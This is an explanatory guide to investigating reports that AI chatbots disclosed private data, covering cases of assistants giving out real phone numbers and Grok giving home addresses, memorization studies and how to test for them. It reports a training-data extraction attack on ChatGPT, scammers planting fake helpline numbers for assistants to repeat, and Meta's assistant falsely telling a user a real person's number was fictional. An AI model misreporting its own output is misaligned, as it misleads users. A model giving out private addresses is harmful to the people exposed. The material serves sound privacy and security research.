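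To replay a request, engineers need the exact input the model received, including the hidden instructions, memories and markers that the user's screen doesn't show. Model output is partly random, so they should repeat the request many times and look for the same kind of behaviour, since the exact details may never recur. A failure to reproduce the problem is weak evidence, because if it occurs once in 10,000 responses, 100 replays will miss it about 99% of the time. Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing their own bug because an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions they tested.

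The last test is the easiest to misread, because a real project with the right name may be public, and the model could have learned about it in training. A real person's name proves little for the same reason. The finding becomes serious when the details are private and another customer has them. Even then, an old document points towards training data, while a document that was open at the time points towards a live leak.

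### How far the evidence should move the estimate

Vivid detail deserves much less weight than a match in the logs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user reports an answer containing a stranger's wedding budget, with the couple's names, a venue and a deposit of €1,850. Suppose also that, before looking at the details, the company thinks 1% of such reports are real leaks.

A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Updating the odds means multiplying them by how many times more likely the evidence is if the conversation was leaked than if it was invented. Nearly every real leak would contain vivid details, but so would perhaps half of all invented conversations, so the details are about twice as likely in a leak. The odds become 2 to 99, which is a probability of 2/101, or about 2%. The reporter was right that the details are evidence of a leak, but they raise the probability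 by only about one percentage point.

Now suppose engineers search the logs and find the same budget in another customer's account, written in the same minute. Such a match might be 1,000 times as likely if there was a leak as if there wasn't. Starting again from odds of 1 to 99, the odds of a leak become 1,000 to 99, which is a probability of 1,000/1,099, or about 91%.

The starting estimate also matters, and it should be higher when several people report the same thing during a known server fault, as they did on 5 June.

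| Probability before the evidence | After vivid detail | After a match in another account |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 1% | 2% | 91% |
| 10% | 18% | 99% |

The factor of 1,000 is reasonable only for a long and distinctive passage. A large assistant may well receive several requests for articles about Colombian sport on the same day. Finding one of those requests would prove little, but finding the same three paragraphs would be much stronger evidence.

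A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence against a leak when it covers more of the relevant conversations. If the search would have found 95% of real leaks, finding nothing lowers the probability of a leak from 1% to about 0.05%. If half the relevant conversations are missing because users deleted them or their contracts require zero data retention, finding nothing lowers it only to about 0.5%.

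## Private phone numbers and addresses given out by chatbots

In March 2026, strangers began contacting Daniel Abraham, a software developer in Israel, for help with the payment app PayBox. Gemini, Google's assistant, had been giving out his phone number as PayBox's customer service line. Abraham wrote to Google on 17 March and got an answer on 4 May, 48 days later.

In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review on Abraham and other people whose phone numbers chatbots had given to strangers. Abraham was clearly real, because people were contacting him, whereas the Cursor and Claude users who saw unfamiliar text had to wonder whether a real person was behind it. But he was badly placed to report the problem because he had taken no part in the conversations, so he had no request identifier and no record of what the users had asked.

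In some of these cases an assistant gives the wrong number for a company, which can easily happen by chance. In others it gives the right number for a named person, which it would almost never do by chance.

### How often an invented number reaches somebody

A chatbot can give out a real person's phone number without a leak, memorized text or a web page, because a number it invents may already be in use. If a region has 10 million possible phone numbers and 6 million are in use, a number chosen evenly at random has a 60% chance of reaching somebody. Users who call ten invented helplines would then disturb about six people on average.

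If a user asks for the number of one particular woman, who has one phone, inventing a number by the same method produces hers once in 10 million attempts. Even if memorization, retrieval and the user's own context together supplied her number in only one such request in a thousand, they would still be 10,000 times as likely as invention to produce it. A correct pairing of name and number therefore probably came from one of those three sources.

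The calculation changes if the model also gets the exchange of a North American number right.

| What the model guesses correctly | Possible numbers left | Chance of reaching somebody | Chance of reaching the named person | Correct pairings expected in a million invented answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area code | 10,000,000 | 60% | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 |
| Area code and exchange | 10,000 | 60% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

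The last column matters to a company with very many users. If its assistant invented a million numbers for named people and always got the first six digits right, about a hundred would be correct by luck. Those hundred people might complain, while nobody would report the other 999,900 answers as disclosures. A second correct detail makes luck a much less likely explanation. If the answer also contains the woman's street address, and the model had a one in 1,000 chance of guessing it, the chance of getting both right is back to one in 10 million.

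Gemini may have invented the number it gave in its answers about PayBox. The repeated contacts don't rule this out, because a model asked nearly the same question many times may repeat the same wrong digits. Google could have checked whether the answers drew on a web page, and could have searched Gemini's training data for Abraham's number. It could also have blocked the number in Gemini's answers before doing either.

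### A number close to a train company's helpline

Barry Smethurst, a record shop worker in the UK, asked Meta's WhatsApp assistant for the helpline of the rail company TransPennine Express after his morning train did not arrive. The assistant gave him the phone number of James Gray, a property executive. *To avoid admitting ignorance* (Belanger, 2025) recounts the case from the Guardian's June 2025 reporting.

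Smethurst asked the assistant where the number had come from. It replied that it had generated digits in the format of a UK mobile number, and that the number was "fictional" and not "associated with anyone". The number was in fact associated with a real person. The assistant's claim to have generated it is weak evidence, as is any assistant's account of its own output.

A Meta spokesperson told the Guardian that the company does not train the assistant on private conversations or on the numbers people use to register for WhatsApp. The spokesperson added that Gray's number was on his business website and had the same first five digits as the rail company's customer service number.

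Meta pointed out both that the number appears on Gray's website and that its first five digits match the helpline's, but these facts suggest different sources. The model may have copied the number from the website, in which case the matching digits are a coincidence. Or it may have started with the helpline's first five digits and invented the rest, in which case it produced a number that happened to be online. British mobile numbers have eleven digits, so there are a million ways to complete the first five. If, say, one in a hundred of those numbers is easy to find online, an invented number would have only a 1% chance of being one of them.

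The model may have written the first five digits of the helpline's number correctly and then continued with a different number it had memorized. This would explain both coincidences, but nobody outside Meta can confirm it. Meta could have checked whether the assistant had searched the web for that answer and, if not, whether Gray's number was in the training data.

Gray told reporters that he had received no calls as a result, so the practical harm was small. But as Belanger points out, Meta's reply doesn't help people whose numbers are not online. An assistant that makes up a number similar to a real helpline's can give out one of theirs just as easily.

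Meta had a similar problem in 2024, when its assistant gave users the phone number of Rob Price, a Business Insider journalist, as its own. It told them they could save the number and add it to a WhatsApp group, and Price ended up in a group of strangers who asked him questions in Spanish. Futurism wrote that the cause was unclear, while ITC.ua thought the number had most likely come from training data, since Price had written about 300 articles. This is plausible if the articles included his number for tips, as many reporters' articles do. Models memorize a phone number much more easily if it appears in hundreds of texts than if it appears once on a business website.

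### The engineer who received calls for pharmacies

The Spanish engineer's case is harder to explain because users were asking about unrelated businesses. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) identifies him only as Fernando, aged 39. In August, an angry customer of an online pharmacy wrote to him on WhatsApp to demand a refund. He explained that he was a private individual, and she sent him a screenshot of Gemini Flash giving his number as the pharmacy's.

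A woman then asked Fernando about prices for laser treatment for menopause symptoms. A man looking for a used mountain bike sent his height and budget. Others called about a mango order in Toledo and about where to take a car for cleaning. Fernando had received at least eight such calls and messages by October. When he could find out which assistant had given out his number, it was usually Gemini Flash. In one case, ChatGPT had given it, next to some Cyrillic text, to a Russian man looking for work as a cook.

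Assistants can invent the same phone number more than once because the way models generate text makes some outputs far more common than others. If they chose numbers evenly, even a second invented number would match the first only once in 10 million times in the region with 10 million numbers. *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026) reports that José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València, thinks the system may have generated the number without retrieving it from any business record.

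Suppose an assistant makes up 50,000 Spanish mobile numbers in three months, and one in every 1,000 is Fernando's. It would give his number to about 50 users, so eight calls would be unsurprising.

Linda Petrini, who researches AI safety, thinks the assistants could plausibly have found the number on web pages that linked it to businesses. Fernando has had the line since 2021 and suspects that a company had it before him. A previous company would explain calls for one kind of business, but not for pharmacies, clinics, bike shops and a restaurant. If a web designer had left the number as sample text on many small companies' sites, that would explain the variety better, but nobody has reported finding such a site.

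An ordinary Google search for the number found nothing, according to Radar Digital. This makes a current web page a less likely source, but training data can include pages that disappeared years ago. The single ChatGPT case is the main evidence against Hernández-Orallo's explanation, which would require two companies' models to make up the same number. That could happen if the number follows a simple pattern, but readers can't check because the press has rightly not printed it. One case is weak evidence, but it still seems slightly more likely that both companies' training data contained old text with the number than that both models made it up.

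Google told El País, which first published the story, that the cause might be a hallucination. Google could have tested that explanation with the same two checks as for Abraham's number.

The callers also disclosed their own data, so a company that counts only Fernando as affected would miss them. The woman who asked about the laser treatment, for example, sent a stranger her name, photograph and health details, believing she was writing to a clinic.

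### What a bystander can prove

In a case much like Fernando's, a Reddit user complained of calls from strangers who wanted a lawyer, a product designer or a locksmith. All of them said they had got the number from Google's AI. Cuthbertson (2026), in *‘AI gave me your number’*, writes that the calls went on for over a month and that the number seemed to be a placeholder for whatever business people asked about. The user sent Google a legal removal request and reported no response.

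Google told Cuthbertson that it has safeguards to keep personal content out of its AI search features, as well as tools for requesting removal. It said it acts when it has "sufficient information to verify that the content appeared" and the content violates its policies. This rule is reasonable for a user who can attach the conversation, but a bystander whose number was given out usually can't, because the evidence is on the callers' phones. Fernando had a screenshot only because the pharmacy customer sent him one.

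A person whose number a chatbot may have given out can ask each caller for a screenshot, the name of the assistant and the time of the answer. Because a phone number is a distinctive string, the company's engineers can search recent answers for it without knowing who asked or what they asked. They need to allow for spaces, hyphens and country codes, and they can search only the conversations the company still holds. But the search can confirm the complaint and show how many other users received the number.

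Criminals are another source of wrong company numbers. Researchers at the security firm Aurascape found that scammers plant fake helpline numbers in places such as Yelp reviews and YouTube comments, next to phrases that people use when looking for an airline's reservations line. An assistant that repeats one of these numbers sends the user to a fraudster. Nothing suggests that scammers planted the numbers of Fernando or the Reddit user, who gained nothing from the calls. Still, a company that receives a report of a wrong helpline should check early whether scammers planted the number, since callers may be losing money.

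### Correct details about named people

Gemini also gave out the phone number of Yael Eiger, a doctoral student at the University of Washington. She, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva study how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026). In another case, ChatGPT produced a professor's home address from property records.

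Neither answer is likely to be a coincidence. The property records suggest retrieval in the professor's case, and OpenAI could confirm this from the record of the search. Before searching the training data for Eiger's number, Google would need to check whether Gemini had fetched a page.

Matt Novak, a journalist at Gizmodo, asked five chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave him a number he had used for many years before moving to Australia, along with an old home address (Novak, 2026, *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*). Both were in a PDF of a freedom of information request he had made to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2016, and ChatGPT appeared to have taken them from there.

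The outdated details suggest a source from the years when Novak still used that number, and the PDF dates from that period. His current account details are therefore an unlikely source. When he asked for another number in California, ChatGPT gave him one for a different Matt Novak in the Los Angeles area. A request about one person can thus expose someone else with the same name, who has even less reason to expect it.

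The other four chatbots withheld his private number. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the only one to recognise that he was asking about himself. It still refused when he claimed it was a matter of life and death. Claude refused even after he said Matt Novak had given him the number but he had forgotten it. The search assistant Perplexity withheld the number but gave out his Signal user name. Gemini suggested his public email addresses and correctly named him as the owner of a phone number he shares freely.

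### The reports on Grok

Grok had behaved very differently five months earlier. For *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Harrison Dupré gave the free web version the names of 33 people who were not public figures, often adding only the word "address". Doxxing means revealing someone's private details, usually where they live.

Ten of the queries immediately returned a correct and current home address, seven returned a former address, and four returned a correct work address. In a dozen cases Grok gave details of other people, often as a list of similar names with addresses. It refused outright only once. These figures add up to 34, so either some categories overlap or the dozen is approximate. Either way, about half of the names produced a current or former home address.

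Grok's answers also included unrequested phone numbers, email addresses, and the names and addresses of relatives. Twice it offered a choice between two answers, both listing people's contact details. Developers commonly use such comparisons to learn which answers users prefer, so xAI may have been asking users to rate disclosures of personal data.

In *Dear Chatbots* (2026), Justin Sherman, a scholar at the US privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), notes that Futurism's screenshots clearly attributed at least some of the addresses to a data broker, a company that collects and sells people's data. Those answers therefore probably came from retrieval, which xAI could have found by reading Grok's output. xAI did not respond to Futurism. Its terms of service prohibit using Grok to violate a person's privacy, but this puts the duty on the user.

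Harrison Dupré found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests. Sherman asked four assistants more generally whether they could provide "someone's home address", then asked two of them where else he could look.

| Assistant | Harrison Dupré, December 2025: addresses of private people | Sherman, January 2026: "someone's home address" | Novak, May 2026: his own phone number |
|---|---|---|---|
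| ChatGPT | Declined | Declined, then described kinds of sources | Gave an old number, and an old address on request |
| Gemini | Declined | Declined, then named people-search sites | Declined and offered public email addresses |
| Claude | Declined | Declined | Declined |
| Grok | Gave current home addresses for 10 of 33 names | Not included | Declined |
| Meta AI | Not included | Declined | Not included |
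| Perplexity | Not included | Not included | Declined, but gave a Signal user name |

xAI may have tightened Grok's rules between December and May, but the table can't establish that. Novak asked about one person, a journalist, and Grok recognised that he was that person. ChatGPT's results show how little one refusal proves, since it declined in two tests and then disclosed an address in the third. Sherman's opening question is also an easy one to refuse because it names nobody. No assistant could have answered it with a particular person's address without first asking whose address he wanted.

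A refusal in a different version of the assistant, or with different search settings, therefore says little about what a reporter saw.

### Whether it matters that the data was already public

Companies often answer these complaints by pointing out that the data was already public, as Meta did about Gray's number. The argument has some force, because an assistant that gives out a number from its owner's website has not revealed a secret, and removing the number from the assistant leaves the website unchanged. Novak recalls that people once considered it normal for American cities to deliver a phone book to every home, listing nearly all residents' numbers and addresses.

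Harrison Dupré acknowledges that Grok could be said to sift through information already on the web, much of it in databases that generally don't violate US federal privacy law.

The Washington researchers and EPIC answer that the chatbot removes the effort of finding the data. Sherman writes that to get a paper record from a government office, someone has to know roughly where the person lives, visit the office, complete the formalities and perhaps wait, while getting the same record from a data broker's site takes little more than a name and a few dollars. Sherman adds that abusers have used such sites for decades to find, stalk and sometimes murder people, so the extra effort of getting paper records was protecting some people.

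An assistant reduces the effort further. Broker sites are crowded and often contradict each other, and Harrison Dupré found Grok efficient at comparing them with social media profiles, workplace websites and school records. Novak's old address was technically public too, but a stranger would have had to know about a 2016 information request or come across it by searching.

One objection is that search engines already do much of this. Sherman accepts that a violent person could find a broker through an ordinary search, and he holds the brokers responsible for selling the data. Researchers could measure how much a chatbot adds, but the published tests don't. Futurism did not run its 33 names through a search engine for comparison. A better experiment would give volunteers the names of consenting people, let half the volunteers use a chatbot and half a search engine, and compare how many correct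 addresses each group found in ten minutes.

Even without that experiment, the effort argument seems stronger than the companies' reply in cases like Grok's. The phone book covered one area and did not list people's children or former addresses, and people could pay or ask to be left out. Looking up a name in another city took some work. Personal details are in practice less public when finding them takes an afternoon than when it takes a single prompt.

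The two sides also mean different things by harm. Replying that a number was "already public" answers the complaint that an assistant revealed a secret, but not Abraham's and Fernando's complaint that assistants attached their numbers to businesses they had nothing to do with. Gray had published his number so that clients could reach him, but the statement that it belonged to a train company was new and false. People in this position get the same calls whether the number came from a website or the model made it up.

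Public availability affects the remedy. If the assistant retrieved the data from a live page, the company can block the data in the assistant's answers, but other assistants can still find the page. The company should therefore tell the person affected which page it was, so that they can ask the site to remove it. If the model memorized the data, removing the page will not change the model's weights, so the company needs a filter or a new version of the model. If the model invented a number, there is no page to remove, and the company should make the assistant say that it doesn't have a number when it has found none.

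Petrini says that Fernando can ask Google and OpenAI to remove his number under the GDPR. So ClearNym, which sells data removal services, was too sweeping, at least about the EU, when it told Cuthbertson that victims cannot order an AI to forget their information and that there is no regulatory oversight. A GDPR request gives Fernando a legal claim, but his largest worry is not knowing who else might receive the number, and he can't find that out without the companies' records.

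## Testing whether a model memorized a person's data

If an assistant gives out a named person's correct phone number and the logs contain no web search or opened file, the developer will suspect that the model memorized it. To check, the developer has to prompt the model and see what it writes, because the weights are billions of numbers with no entry for any one person. Researchers have run tests like this since 2020 but still disagree about how much personal data models memorize.

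### Contact details from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated 600,000 short passages with GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They then looked for passages to which GPT-2 assigned unusually high probability. This alone mostly turned up common or repetitive text, so they also used other measures, such as how much an ordinary compression program could shrink each passage. Compression shrinks repeated phrases far more than it shrinks a stranger's address, so a passage that GPT-2 rated as highly probable but that compressed poorly was a good candidate for memorized text.

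The researchers picked 1,800 candidate passages, searched for them online and sent them all to OpenAI, which compared them with the training data. GPT-2 had memorized 604 of them. Of these, 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. One passage gave a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number, all correct. The researchers got that person's permission before printing a redacted version.

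GPT-2 continues the text it receives, whereas ChatGPT is trained to converse and to decline some requests. At first, this training seemed to have stopped the model from reproducing memorized text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT generate 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from ordinary prompts. Only 0.02% of the tokens belonged to long passages copied from the web.

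The researchers then found a kind of prompt that made the model abandon its conversational style and reproduce training text about 150 times as often. For $200, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages. Of 15,000 sampled outputs, 16.9% contained memorized personal data. The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August, and gave it 90 days to respond before publishing.

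A model can therefore show no sign of memorized personal data under ordinary prompts and still contain a lot of it. A particular disclosure can also be hard to reproduce, since more than 93% of the memorized passages in the ChatGPT experiment came up only once.

### Clues in the prompt

A test can also give a false positive, because a model may produce the right answer without having memorized it. Luo and colleagues designed their January 2026 study to measure how often this happens. They used three models, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, whose training data is public. From that data they took about 49,000 text samples in 32 languages, each containing a person's name, email address and phone number.

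For each prompt they calculated a clue score:

c = (length of the longest unbroken string shared by the prompt and the answer) ÷ (length of the answer)

Suppose a web page gives a company's ten-digit fax number and then its phone number, and the two differ only in the last digit. A prompt that includes the fax number already contains nine of the phone number's ten digits in the right order, so c = 0.9. A model that completes the phone number may be using the general pattern that such numbers tend to be alike, without having memorized this one.

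In the first experiment, each model received the 100 tokens that came before the email address or phone number in the training data. The largest model correctly completed 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average clue score was 0.90 for correct email addresses and 0.50 for incorrect ones, compared with 0.85 and 0.18 for phone numbers. Half of the correct phone numbers came from French pages, where many numbers were nearly the same.

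The researchers then asked the models for people's details by name, sometimes adding the person's phone number or email address as a hint. The largest model got 172 email addresses right (0.06% of its attempts). Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, most of them built from the person's name in a common format. It also got 12 phone numbers right, all in Russian, but each one's digits were already in the email address supplied in the prompt.

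The best evidence for their interpretation is a comparison with 16,826 samples whose email addresses were not in the training data. When the clues were equally strong, the models completed details from these samples about as often as from the training samples. A model can't have memorized an email address that wasn't in its training data, so the clues must explain the successes on these samples, and they probably explain most of the successes on the training samples.

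Luo and colleagues conclude that real memorization of personal data is rare, which seems right for their models, but that doesn't justify dismissing an individual report. The largest model produced at least three correct answers from prompts with clue scores of 0.33 or less, including an email address with a score of zero. That address came from a Belarusian page, and because the score counts only matching characters, it would miss a name written in Cyrillic on the page but in Latin letters in the address. Even so, a company with many users should expect to receive reports about real cases, even if there are only a few among tens of thousands of samples.

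Luo and colleagues also asked the models for lists of phone numbers without naming anyone. The largest model wrote roughly 740,000 numbers, of which 2,074, about 0.28%, were real. With so many numbers, some of the matches may be chance. Giving users 2,074 real phone numbers would still be a serious incident for an assistant, although the rate is small and Luo and colleagues call the result negligible.

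Finally, they tried eight methods, including a variant of their own, that use a model's confidence to judge whether a text was in its training data. Nearly all the results fell between 0.5 and 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model's apparent confidence about a number is therefore not enough for an investigator to conclude that the model memorized it.

### Evidence of more memorization

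Other experiments from 2026 recovered far more. *On the Privacy of LLMs* describes tests on seven older open models whose training data included about half a million emails from the energy company Enron. The largest, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters. Given only an empty email form, it wrote an average of 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in 5,000 attempts.

Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J on the Enron emails, but they asked for people's addresses by name and got only 28 correct answers. The two results are compatible, because a model may be bad at answering "what is her address?" and still write real addresses when the prompt looks like an email. An investigator who tests only direct questions could miss a disclosure that first appeared at the end of a letter.

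The model may not have memorized all 374 addresses, because it could have constructed some by joining a common first name and surname to Enron's domain. *On the Privacy of LLMs* counts them all as leaks because they reveal real people's contact details either way. This is reasonable for measuring exposure, but a developer choosing a remedy still needs to know whether the model memorized an address or constructed it.

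The same tests show how much the prompt affects whether a plausible detail is real. When the researchers had the smaller model GPT-Neo continue sentences such as a request to email someone, it wrote 1,632 different email-like strings per run, of which only 27 matched the Enron data. In the ChatGPT experiment, Nasr and colleagues confirmed real personal data in 85.8% of the outputs that seemed to contain any. They checked against a much larger body of text, which explains part of the difference. The rest is probably because their prompts made ChatGPT reproduce memorized text, while GPT-Neo was completing sentences.

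Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, tested somewhat newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They gave each model the 200 tokens that preceded a phone number, email address or Twitter handle on a web page. The Llama model with 3 billion parameters completed 388 of 3,000 phone numbers, or 13%. That is over 50 times the rate Luo and colleagues found with a model four times as large.

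Part of the gap may come from the longer prompts and from the pages themselves, which belong to a collection that many developers have used. But Nazare and colleagues report one rate for all prompts, whether or not the page includes a nearly identical fax number, so the 13% doesn't measure how many numbers the model had memorized.

The experiment with reworded prompts is more informative. Paraphrasing the English text cut the number of recovered email addresses and handles to between a quarter and a third of the original count. If the models had only been building addresses from people's names, a paraphrase that kept the names should have worked nearly as well. The drop suggests that the exact wording triggered some recall of memorized data, though a paraphrase can also remove useful clues.

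These models are all much smaller than the ones behind today's assistants. Memorization grows with size. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, a model about nine times larger than another leaked about 40 times as many real email addresses. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) reports the same trend for facts about people across 15 models, and more memorization of people with a larger presence on the web. But assistants are also trained to withhold personal details. Developers can measure which effect is stronger in a current assistant much better than outsiders can.

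Outsiders can still test what a model associates with a person's name. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) examines eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and presents a tool for this kind of audit. A correct nationality or native language is weaker evidence of memorization than a correct phone number, since a model can often guess those traits from the name alone.

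### Setting up the test

The developer should test the same version of the model that produced the reported answer, using a fresh account with web search, file access, connected apps and memory turned off. If the person's number still appears, the assistant didn't need to look it up. If it disappears, retrieval or memory becomes a more likely source, but an assistant without search may also decline questions it would otherwise have answered.

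The first prompts should repeat the user's exact words. People reporting a problem often summarise what they typed, and a summary may not reproduce the disclosure. Next, the investigator removes clues one at a time, such as part of the phone number, a colleague's number, an email address with digits in it or the company's web domain. These clues can be anywhere in the context, including earlier messages and the product's hidden instructions.

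The person's name usually has to stay in the prompt, since without it the question isn't about that person. The test therefore works much better for phone numbers than for email addresses, which a model may be able to guess from the name. If a woman's email address is her first name and surname at Gmail, a model that answers correctly could have memorized the address or guessed it. The investigator should record that result as inconclusive, not as evidence that the model didn't memorize the address.

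Testing only in English may also miss memorized data. When Nazare and colleagues translated their prompts into four other languages, the multilingual models still produced up to 69% as many email addresses and 29% as many phone numbers as in English. A web search for a sample of the translations found no copies, so the models had probably never seen them. In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) trained small models further on medical text and then gave them the first few words of a passage. The Italian model reproduced more than 8,000 distinct passages and the English one fewer than 1,000. The researchers started from a different model for each language, so language may not be the cause of the difference. Still, an investigator should at least test in the language of the original conversation.

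Investigators should count refusals separately, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model memorized the number. If an assistant declines 900 out of 1,000 requests, only the other 100 could have shown that. The refusals do show that this version usually protects the person. The developer can also test for memorization in an earlier copy of the model, saved before it was trained as an assistant.

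### Invented people as controls

Suppose a developer asks its model 1,000 times for the phone number of a woman named Marta Keller, and the model gives her real number 12 times. Suppose also that it always gets the first six of the ten digits right because they are common in her town. If it guessed the last four digits at random, it would produce her number 0.1 times in 1,000 tries on average, so luck can't explain the 12 correct answers.

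But the model might give the same number for anyone in that town, much as two assistants kept giving one Spanish engineer's number for unrelated businesses. To find out, the developer asks the same question about 20 invented residents, 1,000 times each. If Keller's number comes up about 240 times in those 20,000 answers, the model gives it regardless of the name. If it never comes up, the model has almost certainly connected the number to her name. If the assistant gave a person's number for a business, the developer should ask about invented businesses instead.

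The invented names have to be as plausible as the real one. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) describes a simple way to make them. To test whether Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash was recalling voter records when it classified American voters by race from their names, the researcher recombined real voters' first names and surnames within each racial group, so that no full name was in the voter files. Gemini did about as well on the invented names. Among Asian voters in North Carolina, for example, its accuracy was 83.0% on real names and 87.2% on invented ones. If Gemini had been relying on recall, it would have done worse on the invented names, so recall didn't explain its accuracy.

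A made-up name can still belong to a real person. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) checked its control names against Wikidata, a public database, to exclude notable people, but acknowledges that some may match private individuals. Using 20 names instead of one limits the effect of a single bad control. A developer can also search its training data for each name beforehand.

### Searching the training data

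Prompting can show that a model produces a number, but the developer needs to search the training data to see whether the model could have learned it there. The search should cover the fine-tuning data as well as the web pages, and again allow for different ways of writing the number. If the developer searches all the training data and finds nothing, memorization is very unlikely.

Outsiders can check a model's answers against its training data only if that data is public. For the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, OLMoTrace finds passages in the training data that contain the same words as an answer. ChatGPT's training data is secret, so Nasr and colleagues built a substitute by combining four public collections into nine terabytes of web text. They indexed it by alphabetically sorting the text that starts at each position, which lets a computer find any string quickly. Building the index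 and running all the searches took three weeks on one large machine. Any text that matched was on the web and so probably in ChatGPT's training data. Text without a match could still have been in the training data, since OpenAI may have used pages that the collection lacked.

To avoid counting coincidences, they required a match of at least 50 tokens. This was double the 25-token limit they had observed for accidental overlaps, using news articles written after the collections were made. A phone number is far shorter than 50 tokens, so an invented one may appear by accident in terabytes of text, perhaps as part of a product code. A match is much stronger evidence of memorization if the person's name is next to the number.

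The number of copies also matters. The Enron tests in *On the Privacy of LLMs* show how steeply recovery rises when a detail is repeated:

| Copies in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| About 50 or more | 26.9% | 26.3% |

These percentages cover all seven models and 315,000 outputs, so any single answer was much less likely to contain a given detail. If a developer finds Keller's number on one old page, memorization shouldn't be the first guess, but it is possible. Carlini and colleagues found memorized text that appeared in only one training document. If the number is in the signature of 200 forum posts, memorization becomes a good explanation.

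### How many tries are enough

Many published tests give the model one try per prompt and always pick the most likely next token, a method called greedy decoding. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), researchers widely accept that a model has memorized known training text if it reproduces the text this way. Failure to reproduce the text is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorized it. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) give an example in which greedy decoding followed a training passage for 36 tokens, then went wrong because the correct next token was only the second most likely, and never recovered. With the random sampling that most assistants use, the same model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage. Luo and colleagues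 used greedy decoding when they tested for particular people's details, so they may have missed some that the model had memorized.

An investigator should therefore repeat each prompt many times with the product's normal settings. If the model produces the person's number with probability p on each try, it fails to do so with probability 1 − p. It fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, provided the tries are independent. The chance of at least one reproduction is therefore:

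1 − (1 − p)^n

If the probability p of reproducing the disclosure in a single try is 0.001, ten tries will reproduce it only about 1% of the time, and a thousand tries about 63% of the time. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes 0.001 as a very conservative threshold for counting a training passage as extractable. Hardly any passage of that length would appear once in a thousand tries by accident. The threshold is less safe for phone numbers. If the model has the first six digits right, a rate of 0.001 is only ten times what random guessing would give, so the controls are still necessary.

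The formula also works in reverse. Suppose the investigator gets no reproductions in n tries and wants to know how large p could still be. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Tries | Chance of at least one reproduction if p = 0.001 | Upper bound on p after no reproductions |
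|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

Ten clean tries are compatible with an assistant that gives out the number in a quarter of its answers (first row), and a support agent who tries only three times learns almost nothing. This is a reason to distrust a report that someone closed as "could not reproduce" after a quick check.

The number of tries needed depends on how many people will ask. After 3,000 tries without a disclosure, the disclosure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If ten people a year ask about Marta Keller, that is at most one disclosure in a century. But if 100,000 people ask for a payment app's helpline and the assistant sometimes gives a private person's number instead, that person could get 100 unwanted calls. In the second case, the developer should either run many more tries or block the number without waiting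 for the result.

Developers can sometimes avoid repeated sampling. Hayes and colleagues point out that anyone who can see a model's token probabilities can calculate p from a single query by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that make up the number. This would give a probability for Keller's number even if it's one in a million. But the calculation covers only one prompt and one way of writing the number, and an assistant that reasons at length before answering creates a slightly different context each time. Sampling full answers is slower but closer to what users see.

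The upper bound has the same limitation, since it applies only to the prompts and settings tested. A thousand failed attempts with one wording are weak evidence that another wording would also fail. If the developer still has other users' questions on the same subject, it can draw the test prompts from those.

The closing note on a report should therefore give the model version, the prompts, the number of tries and refusals, and the resulting upper bound on how often the disclosure occurs. If a second complaint about the same number arrives, a colleague can use a finding like "No reproduction in 1,000 answered tries, so probably below 0.3% for this prompt." This wording also doesn't imply that the reporter was mistaken. If enough people use the assistant, an answer that appears once in 100,000 conversations will reach somebody, and that person will almost never be able to reproduce it.

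## Disclosures through memory features and connected accounts

If a disclosure stops when the developer turns memory off, the data may have come from the user's own account. Users often don't recognise this data. Suppose a woman asks an assistant about travel insurance, and the answer advises her to declare her prostate medication. She reports that the assistant has shown her a stranger's medical record. Her father may have borrowed her tablet in March and asked about his prescription while she was logged in.

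### What assistants save

OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two settings. Saved memories are details that the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, while the chat history setting lets ChatGPT use information from past conversations. But users may not have asked for most saved memories. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) cites research in which ChatGPT had saved 96% of its memory entries without being asked, and 28% of the entries contained personal information. ChatGPT also infers patterns and preferences from earlier chats, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s memory explained*.

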